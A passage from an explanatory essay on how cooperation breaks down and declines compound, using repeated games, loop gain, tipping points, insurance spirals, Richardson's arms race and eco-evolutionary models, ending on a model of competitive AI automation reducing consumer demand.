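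If both players use grim trigger, a player who keeps cooperating gets

R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w).

A player who defects gets T once and P in every later round, which comes to

T + wP/(1 − w).

Cooperating is at least as good when R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w). Multiplying both sides by 1 − w and rearranging gives

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For the fishing payoffs, this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A country that defects gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round. If each round counts for half as much as the one before, those later losses add up to 2. The threat is also believable, because once one country defects in every round from then on, the other does better by defecting too.

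With w at 0.9, two countries that use grim trigger get 30 each over time, and two that always overfish get 10 each. A country that uses grim trigger against one that always overfishes gets 9, and the overfisher gets 14. Each country does best by matching the other, so repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. It's an easy one, because grim trigger is the better choice if there is more than about a 6% chance that the other country is using it.

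Cooperation is then possible but not guaranteed. The mackerel states are few, they deal with one another every year and their catches are mostly public, yet they have overfished for years. Part of the trouble may be that, under the folk theorem, nearly every division of the catch that leaves all of them better off than continued overfishing could be an equilibrium, and the states still have to pick one.

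Secrecy makes cooperation harder to sustain. If the others notice a defection only after k rounds, the defector collects 5 in each of those rounds, and the condition becomes wᵏ ≥ 0.5. This requires w to be at least 0.71 for a delay of two rounds and at least 0.93 for a delay of ten.

Cooperation is harder in large groups mainly because someone is more likely to make a mistake. In the earlier example of a shared benefit, the minimum w rises only from 0.26 with ten people to 0.33 with a thousand. But if each person has a 1% chance of accidentally failing to contribute, ten people get through a round without an accident 90% of the time, while a thousand do so only about once in 23,000 rounds. Under grim trigger, one accident ends cooperation for good. More forgiving strategies survive mistakes better, but players still need a way to punish the culprit without hurting everyone else, which a fleet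 can't do if it retaliates by overfishing.

Even patient players can be tempted to defect if a single round offers a large enough gain. With w at 0.9, cooperation survives as long as no round offers a defector more than 21. If a player can win a lasting advantage worth more than that, as some people expect the first developer of very advanced AI to do, the threat of later punishment isn't enough to deter defection. A known last round also undermines cooperation, because nobody can punish a defection in it. Players who foresee this have no reason to cooperate in the round before, or in the one before that. Cooperation can also weaken if the shared state is declining, because players have less to look forward to.

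### Telling the locks apart

Since each lock needs a different remedy, it helps to ask what a party would do if one thing about its situation changed.

| Question | If yes, the lock is | What could release it |
|---|---|---|
| Would the party hold back if it were certain the others would? | Expectations | A guarantee or commitment that everyone believes |
| Would it do better by carrying on even then? | Dominance | Fines, payments, or repeated dealings in the open |
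| Would it stay out if it could start again with nothing spent? | Past commitment | Stopping together, or agreeing a spending limit before the start |
| If all the present parties held back, would newcomers displace them? | Selection | Rules that cover newcomers, or customers and staff who favour restraint |

Parties' own explanations for not changing course aren't very reliable. A government that intends to overfish whatever its neighbours do has good reason to say that it is only waiting for them to stop. It's more informative to look at what a party did when the others held back, or whether it ever held back first.

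A situation can also have several obstacles to change at once. The EU's early cut suggests that expectations were one obstacle, but a promise among the established mackerel fleets might not have been enough, since one made in 2005 could easily have left out Iceland, whose large catches came later.

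## How a feedback loop produces a decline

An equilibrium by itself doesn't change. In the first fishing table, two countries that both set high quotas get 1 each every year. For conditions to keep getting worse, something has to change from one year to the next, and a reinforcing loop can cause that change.

Platt's railway is a simple case. Suppose the company loses 1,000 passengers to a new road and responds by running fewer trains. The size of the decline depends on how many more passengers leave after each round of cuts.

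### Loop gain

If losing 1,000 passengers leads to cuts that drive away another 500, the loop gain, g, is 500/1,000, or 0.5. If g stays the same, the next round of cuts drives away 250, and the one after that 125. The total loss is

1,000 × (1 + g + g² + g³ + …) = 1,000/(1 − g),

as long as g is below 1. For a shock of any size, the total effect is shock/(1 − g), and economists call 1/(1 − g) the multiplier.

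| Passengers lost after | g = 0.5 | g = 0.9 | g = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new road alone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 round of cuts | 1,500 | 1,900 | 2,100 |
| 5 rounds | 1,969 | 4,686 | 7,716 |
| 10 rounds | 1,999 | 6,862 | 18,531 |
| 20 rounds | 2,000 | 8,906 | 64,002 |
| In the end | 2,000 | 10,000 | No limit |

With g at 0.5, the railway loses twice as many passengers in total as it first lost to the road, and the decline soon stops. With g at 0.9, it loses ten times as many, but the decline still stops. With g at 1.1, each round of losses is larger than the one before until something else changes. For example, the government might take over the line, or the railway might run out of passengers.

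It's hard to tell early on which kind of decline is under way. After one round of cuts, the railway has lost 1,900 passengers if g is 0.9 and 2,100 if it is 1.1. Total losses keep rising in both cases, so it's more useful to check whether each round's loss is smaller than the last. When g is close to 1, a small error in estimating it also makes a large difference to the predicted final loss. If g is actually 0.95 instead of 0.9, the railway eventually loses 20,000 passengers instead of 10,000.

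Climate scientists use the same arithmetic. Roe (2009), in *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red*, estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.2 to 1.3°C if nothing else responded. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. A loop gain of 0.5 would double the warming to about 2.5°C, where it would stop. Roe says people often assume, wrongly, that positive feedback must run away. (He calls g the "feedback factor" and uses "gain" for the multiplier, so the same word can mean different things in different books.)

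A decline can also last for years with g well below 1 if new shocks keep arriving. Suppose a new road opens every year and each one takes 1,000 passengers from the railway. With g at 0.5, the railway eventually loses about 2,000 passengers a year. The roads cause that decline and the loop doubles it, so it will end soon after the road-building stops. With g at 1.1, the decline would continue even if nobody built another road.

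### Tipping points

So far, g has been the same however many passengers the railway had left. In practice, a railway with nearly full trains can lose a few passengers without cutting anything, and one with nearly empty trains has few left to lose. Between these extremes, losing a few passengers can lead to large cuts. A graph of next year's passengers against this year's would be S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

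One curve with this shape is y = 3x² − 2x³, where x is this year's passengers as a share of the railway's capacity and y is next year's share.

| Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 72% | 80% | 90% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 28% | 20% | 10% | 3% |

This railway has two stable states, full trains and no passengers, with a tipping point between them at 50%. It could stay at 50% in theory, but any disturbance would move it away, because g is 1.5 at that level. If it starts two percentage points above or below 50%, it will be about three points away a year later.

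Whether the railway recovers depends on how many passengers it has left after a strike. If a strike costs a full railway 40% of its passengers, nearly all of them will be back within five years. If it costs the railway 60%, the rest will leave too, even though the strike is over and the road, the fares and the passengers' preferences are the same in both cases. To save the railway, someone would have to bring back enough passengers to raise their number above 50% of the original total. The sound bank in the earlier example had a similar tipping point at 60 withdrawals.

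In *The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions* (1933), the economist Irving Fisher compared a tipping point to the angle beyond which a tilted ship stops righting itself and tips further until it capsizes. He thought depressions could work the same way. When people have borrowed too much, they rush to sell goods and assets to repay their loans. The selling pushes prices down, which makes each dollar they still owe worth more.

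Suppose debtors repay 10% of what they owe. If prices fall by 5%, the real value of their remaining debt is 0.90/0.95, or about 95% of what it was, so they owe less in real terms. If prices fall by 15%, the real value is 0.90/0.85, or about 106%, so they owe more. Fisher summed up this second case as "The more the debtors pay, the more they owe". He expected it only where debts were already very large, and thought that with smaller debts the economy would recover on its own. He called his conclusions tentative and admitted that he had stated them without proof.

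### An insurance spiral

Health insurance can produce a decline whose steps are easy to follow. Suppose five customers have expected medical costs of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 a year. The insurer has to charge them all the same premium, which it sets at the average expected cost of its current customers. People dislike risk, so each will pay up to 1.2 times their own expected cost.

The first premium is 300. The two healthiest customers would pay at most 120 and 240, so they leave. The other three cost 400 on average, so the premium rises to 400. The customer who costs 300 would pay at most 360, so that customer leaves too. The premium then rises to 450. The customer who costs 400 would pay up to 480, so the spiral stops with two customers left.

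| Premium | Costs of those who stay if each pays up to 1.2 times their own cost | Costs of those who stay if each pays up to 1.1 times |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300, 400, 500 | 300, 400, 500 |
| 400 | 400, 500 | 400, 500 |
| 450 | 400, 500 | 500 |
| 500 | – | 500 |

If each customer will pay only 1.1 times their own cost, the customer who costs 400 will pay no more than 440, so they leave too. The last customer then pays 500, the expected cost of their care. A small difference in how much people value insurance determines whether the spiral stops at two customers or one.

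This decline does not hurt every customer. With the 1.2 limit, the two sickest customers now pay 450 instead of 300, and the customer who costs 300 has lost cover that was worth 60 more to them than the original price. But the two healthiest customers are better off uninsured than paying 300, because at that price they would have been subsidising the others.

The result is different under the joint baseline. Suppose the insurer could charge the three healthiest customers 110, 220 and 330, and the other two 420 each. It would collect 1,500, enough to cover everyone's expected costs, and all five would be better off than after the spiral. So whether the spiral is lose-lose depends on whether the insurer can observe people's risks and is allowed to charge for them.

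### What happened at Harvard

*Paying for Health Insurance* (Cutler and Reber, 1998) describes a real spiral in the health insurance of Harvard University employees. Harvard offered a generous Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan with a wide choice of doctors, and several cheaper plans with fewer choices. It paid much of the extra cost of the generous plan, which about 20% of employees chose. In 1995, to save money, Harvard began contributing the same amount whichever plan an employee picked.

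| | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of the generous plan for a family | $519 | $1,017 | $2,167 |
| Full family premium for the plan | $6,395 | $6,238 | $7,251 |

The new rule caused the rise in what families paid in 1995, and the loop caused most of the rise in 1996. Employees who left after the first increase were 46 years old on average, while those who stayed were 50. The plan lost money on its older, sicker members, so Blue Cross raised the full premium by about 16% after inflation. The members who then left had cost 20% less than the plan's average in 1995, while those who stayed had cost 11% more. By 1996 only 8% of employees were in the plan. It lost money again that year, and Harvard and Blue Cross agreed to close it in 1997.

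The evidence is unusually good because the new rule didn't apply to all employees at once. Two unions, representing about 3,000 of the 10,000 full-time employees, didn't accept it until 1996. Among employees with family policies, the generous plan's share fell from 25% to 21% in 1995 where the rule applied, and stayed at 11% among members of the two unions. When the rule was extended to those members in 1996, the plan's share among them fell to 4%.

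In an earlier version of the paper, Cutler and Reber estimated that the departure of healthier members made the long-run response to the price change three times as large as the short-run one. A multiplier of three means a loop gain of about two thirds, so the plan should have shrunk but survived. Since it closed, either the estimate was too low or the gain rose as the membership got sicker.

Even this completed spiral wasn't a loss for everyone. Cutler and Reber estimate that people ending up in the wrong plans cost 2–4% of what Harvard had been spending on health insurance. But the reform also made insurers compete harder, which lowered Harvard's premiums by 5–8% of that spending, mostly at the expense of insurers' profits. Harvard could have compensated the employees who lost the generous plan and still saved money. Society as a whole was worse off, because the lower premiums only moved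 money from insurers to Harvard.

### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, worked out a loop with two parties while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. If x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, his equations for how fast each level changes are

dx/dt = ky − ax + c

dy/dt = mx − by + d.

The reaction rates, k and m, measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms. The restraint rates, a and b, measure how much the cost and fatigue of keeping its own arms hold each country back. The constants c and d represent each country's grievances, and are positive if the country is dissatisfied and negative if it is content.

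If the second country keeps one more unit of arms, the first ends up with k/a more, because at that point its restraint cancels its reaction. Each of those units leads the second country to add m/b. One trip round the loop therefore multiplies a change by km/(ab), which is the loop gain. The arms race runs away if the product of the reaction rates, km, exceeds the product of the restraint rates, ab.

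Suppose both restraint rates are 2 and both grievances are 10. If both reaction rates are 1, then km is 1 and ab is 4, and each country settles at 10 units of arms, compared with 5 if neither reacted to the other. If both reaction rates are 3, then km is 9, which is more than ab, and both countries' arms grow without limit. Starting from 10 units each, the countries have about 44 each after one year, 138 after two and 392 after three.

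Two countries can get into a runaway arms race without any grievance. If the reaction rates stay at 3 but both countries are content, with grievances of −10, there is now a tipping point at 10 units each. If both start with 9, they disarm completely in a little over two years, but if both start with 11, they arm without limit. According to *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of Florida State University lecture notes, Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggression is really defensiveness.

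He tested the model on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which totalled £199 million in 1909 and £289 million in 1913. The yearly increases were £5.6 million, £10.1 million, £23.8 million and £50.3 million. When he plotted each increase against the level of spending, the points lay close to a straight line with a slope of 0.73 a year. According to that line, spending would have stayed constant at about £195 million, so by 1909 the four countries were just past the tipping point.

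The fit is impressive, but it rests on four data points, and Richardson assumed that the two alliances had the same reaction and restraint rates. In *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, Smith (2020) adds that budgets could have grown in the same way for reasons inside each country, such as pressure from arms makers, or because both sides were reacting to a third party. He finds limited evidence that equations like Richardson's stay stable over time. India and Pakistan seemed to follow them from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship broke down at about the time both acquired nuclear weapons.

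The result also depends on what the countries react to. If each responds to the gap between the other's arms and its own, its reaction weakens as it catches up, and the loop gain is always below 1. With reaction rates of 3, restraint rates of 2 and grievances of 10, both countries' arms levels would settle at 5. Richardson thought this kind of rivalry had some effect, but he rejected it as a full description of arms races because runaway races do happen.

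Lewis Fry Richardson described his arms race equations as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The equations contain a feedback loop, because each country arms in response to the other, but neither country compares its payoffs or asks whether it could do better by stopping. An arms race modelled as a prisoner's dilemma has no feedback loop, and each country arms because it would be worse off if it alone stopped.

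### Balancing loops

A balancing loop returns a change in the opposite direction, so its loop gain is negative. Suppose that for every 100 passengers the railway loses, the worse timetable drives away another 110. The company also cuts fares to fill its empty seats, which wins back 30. The combined gain is 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8. The loss of 1,000 passengers now grows to 5,000 and stops, whereas without the cheaper fares it would grow without limit. If the cheaper fares won back only 5 passengers, the combined gain would be 1.05 and the decline would continue, though more slowly.

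Reinforcing loops add up in the same way. Roe gives the example of one loop that would multiply a change by 1.5 and another that would multiply it by 2. Together they multiply it by 6, because their gains of 1/3 and 1/2 add up to 5/6. Loops with gains of 0.5 and 0.6 would each stop if they acted alone, but together they would run away. Someone who checked them one at a time could wrongly conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

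Even when a brake exists, it can be too weak or too slow. In the arms race example, the countries that armed without limit had the same restraint rates as the countries that settled at 10. Cheaper fares won't save the railway if passengers take two years to come back and the company goes bankrupt in one.

*The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (CitriniResearch, 2026) describes a hypothetical loop with "no natural brake", in which AI layoffs reduce consumer spending and the fall in spending leads to more layoffs. The trading firm Citadel Securities replied in *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), which listed possible brakes such as the rising cost of computing power and government support for incomes.

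"No natural brake" is a claim that balancing loops are missing or too weak to matter. Even a convincing description of the reinforcing loop isn't evidence for that claim. People who make it need to look for plausible brakes and show that each is absent, weak or slow. Their critics have to show that the brakes are strong enough to bring the combined gain below 1, not just name them.

Past recoveries are some evidence that the forces that stop a decline work, but mainly for shocks of a similar size. For example, a ship may right itself after ordinary waves for years without its crew learning how far it can tilt before it capsizes.

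## When worsening conditions change the choices themselves

The games so far had fixed payoffs, and most of the loops ran without anyone weighing up choices. Real fishing fleets change the size of the fish stock, which then changes their incentives. Scarcity can encourage restraint, because catching the last few fish costs more than they sell for, but it can also push skippers to keep fishing hard if they have loans to repay and can't afford a lean year. Whether a decline stops by itself depends largely on which effect is stronger.

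### Two linked equations

Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, built a model that much later work starts from. Suppose many herders share a pasture. Let x be the share of herders who cooperate by limiting their herds, and let n be the condition of the pasture, from 0 (bare) to 1 (lush). Herders meet in random pairs, and their payoffs depend on both their choices and n. The two equations are

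ε dx/dt = x(1 − x)(payoff from cooperating − payoff from defecting)

dn/dt = n(1 − n)(θx − (1 − x)).

In the first equation, cooperation spreads when cooperators do better than defectors, because herders copy whoever is doing well. The factor x(1 − x) slows the change when nearly everyone already makes the same choice. The smaller ε is, the faster choices change compared with the pasture. In the second equation, θ is the good each cooperator does the pasture, divided by the harm each defector does. The pasture improves when x is above 1/(1 + θ), so if θ is 2, it improves when more than a third of the herders cooperate.

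Suppose the payoffs on a lush pasture are those of the original fishing table (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 and 0 if only one defects). What happens next depends on the payoffs when the pasture is bare. Here are two possibilities:

- **Defecting still pays best.** A bare pasture takes 1 off every payoff, so defecting is as tempting as before.
- **Cooperating pays best.** Large herds starve on a bare pasture, so defectors get 0. A cooperator gets 2 when paired with another cooperator and 1 when paired with a defector.

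On a half-grazed pasture, the payoffs are halfway between those on a lush pasture and those on a bare one. The table shows one run of each case, with θ = 2 and ε = 1.

| Time | Cooperators, if defecting still pays best | Pasture | Cooperators, if cooperating pays best | Pasture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 50% | 82% | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 71% | 45% | 89% |
| 4 | 3% | 35% | 11% | 83% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 7% | 5% | 50% |
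| 8 | under 0.1% | 1% | 11% | 17% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 46% | 11% |
| 12 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 82% | 51% |

In the first run, the average payoff falls from about 2.3 to nearly 0, even though four fifths of the herders cooperate at the start. The pasture improves for a while because the cooperators take time to switch, so someone who watched only the grass would notice the problem too late.

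In the second run, overgrazing strips the pasture until large herds are no longer profitable. Cooperators then do better and spread, the grass grows back, and large herds become tempting again. Weitz and his co-authors call this repeated decline and recovery an oscillating tragedy of the commons.

The first run has no reinforcing loop between the pasture and the choices. Defecting is equally tempting at every level of n, so damage to the pasture gives herders neither a further reason to defect nor a reason to stop. A reinforcing loop appears if the payoffs of the second case are swapped, so that cooperating has the higher payoff on a lush pasture and defecting has the higher payoff on a bare one. Hungry herders might behave like this. If a third of them cooperate and the pasture is at 60%, cooperation spreads and the pasture recovers fully. If the pasture is at 40% instead, cooperation dies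 out and it goes bare.

Ito and Yamamichi (2024), in *A complete classification of evolutionary games with environmental feedback*, analysed every pairing of four types of game on a rich and a depleted resource. They found that the outcome often depended on the starting point when defecting was not dominant on the rich resource. Population limits also affect the outcome. In the model in *Game-environment feedback dynamics in growing population* (Das Bairagya, Mondal and colleagues, 2021), the number of users grows towards a maximum. As it does, the payoffs shrink to nothing, so people stop switching between cooperating and defecting. The resource then recovers or collapses depending on how many cooperators are left.

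### The payoff to going first

Weitz and his co-authors also worked out the outcome for every type of game on a bare pasture, assuming that defecting is the dominant strategy on a lush one.

| On a bare pasture, cooperating pays best | Result |
|---|---|
| Never | Collapse |
| Only if others cooperate | Collapse |
| Only if others defect | Collapse if too few cooperate, otherwise a partly grazed pasture |
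| Always | Cycles, or a partly grazed pasture |

In the second row, the pasture ends up bare even if a large enough group of herders cooperates, which is surprising because herders on a bare pasture are in an assurance game. The cooperators bring the grass back, but defecting is dominant on a lush pasture, so cooperation breaks down. The defectors strip the pasture again, and then nobody gains by being the first to stop.

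In the third row, cooperators survive on the bare pasture but may be too few to restore it. In one of the paper's examples, θ is 0.2, so the pasture needs more than 83% of herders to cooperate. The payoffs hold cooperation at 75%, so the pasture collapses. Increasing the payoff for cooperating with a defector from 4 to 9 would raise cooperation to 89%, enough for the pasture to partly recover.

*Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay, 2020) describes the same model using four incentives. When the resource is rich, a person may gain by leading or following a "gold rush" (leading means overusing the resource before anyone else does). When it is poor, a person may gain by leading or following an "environmental movement". The collapsed state can last only if nobody gains by leading the movement.

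These incentives also determine how cycles develop. The swings grow if the product of the two incentives to follow is larger than the product of the two incentives to lead, and die away if it is smaller. In the second run above, both products are 2, so each cycle repeats the last. In one of Weitz's examples, the product is 1.5 for following and 2.85 for leading, so the herders settle down, with a third cooperating and the pasture at about 40%.

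Growing cycles are dangerous because each one brings the pasture closer to bare and keeps it there longer. In the equations, the pasture always recovers because a tiny fraction of cooperators survives. But real populations are finite, and when Lin and Weitz (2019) simulated 10,000 individuals in *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons*, chance eventually ended the cycles at one extreme. They also found that when individuals interacted only with their neighbours, cooperators formed clusters, which could save the resource in some assurance games. In games where cooperating is the better choice only if others defect, local interaction made collapse more likely.

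In Georgia Tech's *Game Theory Shows How Tragedies of the Commons Might be Averted*, Weitz concluded that "idealism matters", because a small group of cooperators can gradually improve conditions for everyone. This holds in his model only when the first to cooperate benefit from doing so. They didn't in the first run, and even 82% of the herders cooperating couldn't save the pasture. Idealists who kept cooperating at a loss might do better, but the model has none, because everyone in it eventually copies whoever earns more.

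### Resources that recover by themselves

In Weitz's model, the pasture improves only when cooperators look after it. Fish breed without anyone's help, so Tilman and his co-authors modeled a resource that grows on its own. Suppose a fish stock levels off at 100 if nobody fishes, at 80 if every boat fishes lightly, and at 20 if every boat fishes heavily.

Suppose boats break even when the stock is 50. Above 50, more effort brings more profit, so boats switch to high effort. Below 50, more effort brings a bigger loss, so they switch back to low effort. The stock settles at 50, with half the boats at high effort and half at low. Nobody makes a profit at that level, which is close to Gordon's result that open access destroys the surplus from a fishery. If better engines lowered the break-even stock to 10, high effort would always be profitable and the stock would settle at 20, which is a bad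 outcome but not one that keeps getting worse.

In this simple fishery, fishers never overshoot and produce cycles. Tilman and his co-authors also found no cycles when they let the price fall as catches rose. Cycles did appear in some cases when fishers became more skilled at a method as more people used it, because that gave them an extra reason to choose the method most others were using. In models where the resource has its own growth or decay, cycles also require the resource to change slowly enough compared with people's choices.

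The boats in this model don't plan ahead, but the two countries in *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) do. Each country knows that the fish it leaves will breed, but also that its rival will catch some of them. If the fish left after this year's catch are a share y of the unfished stock, next year's stock is a share y^α, where α is below 1. Each country values its catch by its logarithm, so an extra tonne matters more when catches are small. It gives next year a weight of β relative to this year.

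If the two countries cooperate, they leave a share αβ of the stock in the sea. If they compete, they leave only αβ/(2 − αβ). With α at 0.5 and β at 0.8, these shares are 40% and 25%.

| Year | Stock, rivals | Catch for each rival | Stock, acting as one | Catch for each partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 37.5 | 100 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 50 | 18.8 | 63 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 35 | 13.3 | 50 | 15.1 |
| 3 | 30 | 11.1 | 45 | 13.5 |
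| 4 | 27 | 10.2 | 42 | 12.7 |
| In the end | 25 | 9.4 | 40 | 12.0 |

The rivals catch more in the first year and less in every later one. Neither can do better by being the only one to fish less, so the game has both a shared loss and a lock. The stock falls by 70% in three years, as it might in a runaway decline, but then the fall slows and stops because a small stock grows back faster in proportion to its size. The 25 units the rivals leave at the start double to 50, while the 6.25 units they leave at the end quadruple to 25. This balancing loop holds the stock at 25 even though the countries never cooperate.

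### Evolutionary suicide

In some populations, nothing stops conditions from worsening. In *evolutionary suicide*, natural selection favours a trait that eventually drives the whole population extinct. *General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics* (2022) mentions one possible example, parasites that compete with one another until they destroy their shared host.

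A small made-up model shows how this can happen. Suppose animals hunt in a group and share the catch. Let N be the size of the population, a the average effort they put into hunting, and s one animal's own effort. An animal's line then grows at the rate

4aN(1 − N) − 0.45 − 0.1s.

The first term is its share of the food, which is small if there are too few hunters to catch anything or too many to feed. The other terms are the death rate and the loss from its own effort. In a large population, one animal's effort hardly affects a, so an animal that hunts slightly less gets the same food with less effort. Its descendants spread until they replace the others, and then a variant that hunts even less appears.

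| Average hunting effort | Population settles at |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% |
| 0.8 | 79% |
| 0.6 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.49 | Extinct |

Each new variant makes less effort than the one before and grows faster when the two live side by side, by 0.01 for every 0.1 of effort saved. But each one also leaves the population smaller. Halving the effort reduces the population from 84% to 50%, and a small further reduction wipes it out. Below an effort of 0.5, deaths exceed births at every population size, so unlike the fish stock, the population can't recover once it shrinks.

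In one model, fewer fish means faster regrowth for each remaining fish, whereas in the other, each hunter gets less food once the group is small enough. Laziness also gives the same advantage at every population size, so selection keeps favoring it as the danger grows. Humans can at least foresee a threshold like this and agree to stay away from it.

### When decline makes cooperation easier or harder

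People who deal with each other repeatedly can punish defection, but a declining resource changes how much they have to lose. With the original fishing payoffs, grim trigger supports cooperation when players value the next round at least half as much as the current one.

Suppose two countries value a payoff next round at 0.6 times the same payoff now. Cooperating is then worth 7.5 in total and defecting 6.5, so they cooperate. Now suppose warming seas shrink every payoff by a fifth each round, whatever anyone does. The same choice next round is then worth only 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 times what it is worth now. Cooperating is worth about 5.8 in total and defecting about 5.9, so cooperation collapses. This happens because future payoffs are smaller, even though both countries are as patient as before.

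The effect reverses if only defection causes the decline. Suppose the payoffs stay the same while both countries cooperate, and shrink by a fifth each round after either defects. Cooperating is again worth 7.5, but defecting is worth only about 5.9, down from 6.5 when the stock never shrank. The minimum weight for cooperation falls from 0.5 to about 0.46. If one defection destroyed the fishery altogether, the minimum would fall to 0.4.

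*Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues, 2018) studies this second effect. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate, which means giving up 1 point to give the other player a benefit. The benefit is 2 points if both cooperated in the previous round and 1.2 if either defected. One possible strategy is *win-stay, lose-shift*, in which a player cooperates if both made the same choice last round and defects otherwise. When both players use it, they respond to a single defection by both defecting for one round and then return to cooperating.

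| | Three rounds of cooperation | One defection, then two rounds of win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit always 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.4 |
| Benefit always 2 | 3 | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 |
| Benefit falls from 2 to 1.2 after a defection | 3 | 2 + 0 + 0.2 = 2.2 |

Defecting is profitable if the benefit is always 1.2 and breaks even if it is always 2, but it loses if defection reduces the benefit from 2 to 1.2. In general, cooperation is stable if twice the higher benefit, minus the lower one, is at least twice the cost. Hilbe and his co-authors write that defectors "lose out twice", because the other player stops cooperating and the resource deteriorates.

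They also simulated groups of four whose contributions to a shared pot grew by up to 60%. If the pot never deteriorated, members cooperated 15% of the time. Cooperation rose to 68% if the damage came only after most of the group had defected, 77% if the pot lost a little value with each extra defector, and 90% if a single defector removed the whole 60%. In a related two-player game, average payoffs were highest when mutual cooperation sometimes, but not always, restored the better game.

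A fragile resource can therefore be easier to protect than a robust one, but only if each player has a noticeable effect on it. If a thousand fleets share a stock, one fleet's extra catch barely changes it, so the threat of decline gives that fleet little extra reason for restraint. Players may also not know how depleted the resource is. Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, found that this knowledge makes cooperation possible in some games, but that in others players cooperate most without it.

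In *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games*, Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) extended Weitz's model to repeated interactions. Each player has one probability of cooperating after the other player cooperates and another after the other defects, and both probabilities evolve. Strategies close to tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, could restore the resource completely even if defecting was dominant in a single round at every level of n. But populations that began with less cooperative strategies could still end in collapse.

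Mandal and colleagues then added an outside institution that rewards people for cooperating with a defector and punishes people for defecting against a cooperator. To prevent collapse from every starting point, the reward when the resource is depleted has to exceed what a person gives up by cooperating. Punishment can't replace that reward, because when everyone defects there is no cooperator to exploit, so nobody is fined. The reward makes it worthwhile to be the first to cooperate, which is necessary for leaving a collapsed state in Tilman's analysis. In the model the reward money comes from outside, but a real community would have to raise it while its resource was depleted.

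### When decline is inexorable

Suppose everyone is already defecting. The decline will continue all the way down if all of these conditions hold:

1. At every level of the shared state still to come, a party that cooperates alone does worse than one that defects.
2. If everyone defects, the state keeps falling at every one of those levels.
3. No retaliation, agreement or outside rule makes cooperation worthwhile on the way down.

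The decline is lose-lose only if it also leaves every party worse off than they would have been under an agreement they could have kept. If some people are still cooperating, collapse is certain only if their cooperation would break down too. In Weitz's model, cooperation always breaks down if defecting is each person's best choice whatever others do when the resource is plentiful, and nobody gains by being the first to cooperate when it is depleted.

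In models like Weitz's, payoffs change in a straight line with n, so the first condition only needs checking at the two extremes. If going first loses on both a lush and a bare pasture, it loses everywhere in between. Real payoffs may not follow a straight line, and then restraint could be the better choice at some level in between even if it loses at both extremes.

These conditions are hard to meet because each has to hold at every level, and one exception can stop the decline. The Great Fish War fails the second condition when the stock reaches 25. The cycling pasture fails the first once n drops below a half. The third fails in Hilbe's repeated games, so cooperation can survive there even when both countries want to exploit each other and neither gets to. The hunting animals meet all three conditions once their effort falls below 0.5.

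A decline that can stop may still do great harm. It may stop only at a level that ruins most of the parties, or pass a tipping point before anyone gains by holding back. But to show that a decline can't stop, we need to know how people's incentives and the resource will change under conditions worse than any yet seen, as well as that people have a reason to defect and conditions are worsening today.

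After their stock fell below its critical threshold, the mackerel states agreed to follow the scientific advice on their total catch for 2027. This one case suggests that scarcity weakened the temptation to overfish. It fits the cycling pasture better than the collapsing one, but if so, the temptation should return as the stock recovers.

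## AI, layoffs and falling consumer demand

Wages pay for much of what households buy, so employers share a pool of consumer demand, as fishing fleets share a stock of fish. A company that replaces staff with AI keeps the money it saves on wages. When its former staff then spend less, other companies lose most of the sales.

Some people conclude that competing firms will automate more than is good for any of them. Others go further and say that layoffs will cause more layoffs until the economy shrinks. The second claim depends on a reinforcing loop, and the case for it is much weaker.

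### One firm's saving, every firm's lost sales

Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University and Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania modelled the smaller claim, and TMCnet's *New BU Research Reveals an "AI Layoff Trap"* (2026) summarises their work. Suppose N identical firms sell to the same customers. A worker costs w per task and AI costs c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Displaced workers lose part of their income and spend less, so each automated task reduces the firms' total sales by ℓ. The firms divide sales equally, so the one that automated the task loses only ℓ/N.

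Suppose a worker's wage is 1 and AI costs 0.30, so the saving s is 0.70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their old pay, for example in worse jobs, and lose the other 0.70. They would have spent half of that on these firms' products, so the lost demand ℓ is 0.35. With seven firms, a firm that automates saves 0.70 per job and loses only its one-seventh share of the lost demand, or 0.05.

Some tasks are harder to hand over to AI than others. The model represents this with an extra cost of ka²/2, where a is the share of its tasks that a firm automates. Compared with no automation, the firm's profit per task changes by

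sa − ka²/2 − ℓā,

where ā is the average share automated across all N firms. If a firm automates slightly more, it gains s, pays ka and loses ℓ/N. It stops when these balance, at

a = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

If the firms chose together to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole of ℓ and stop at

a = (s − ℓ)/k.

When k is 1, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, but the seven firms would choose 35% if they decided together. The table shows how one firm's gain per task depends on its own choice and the choices of the other six.

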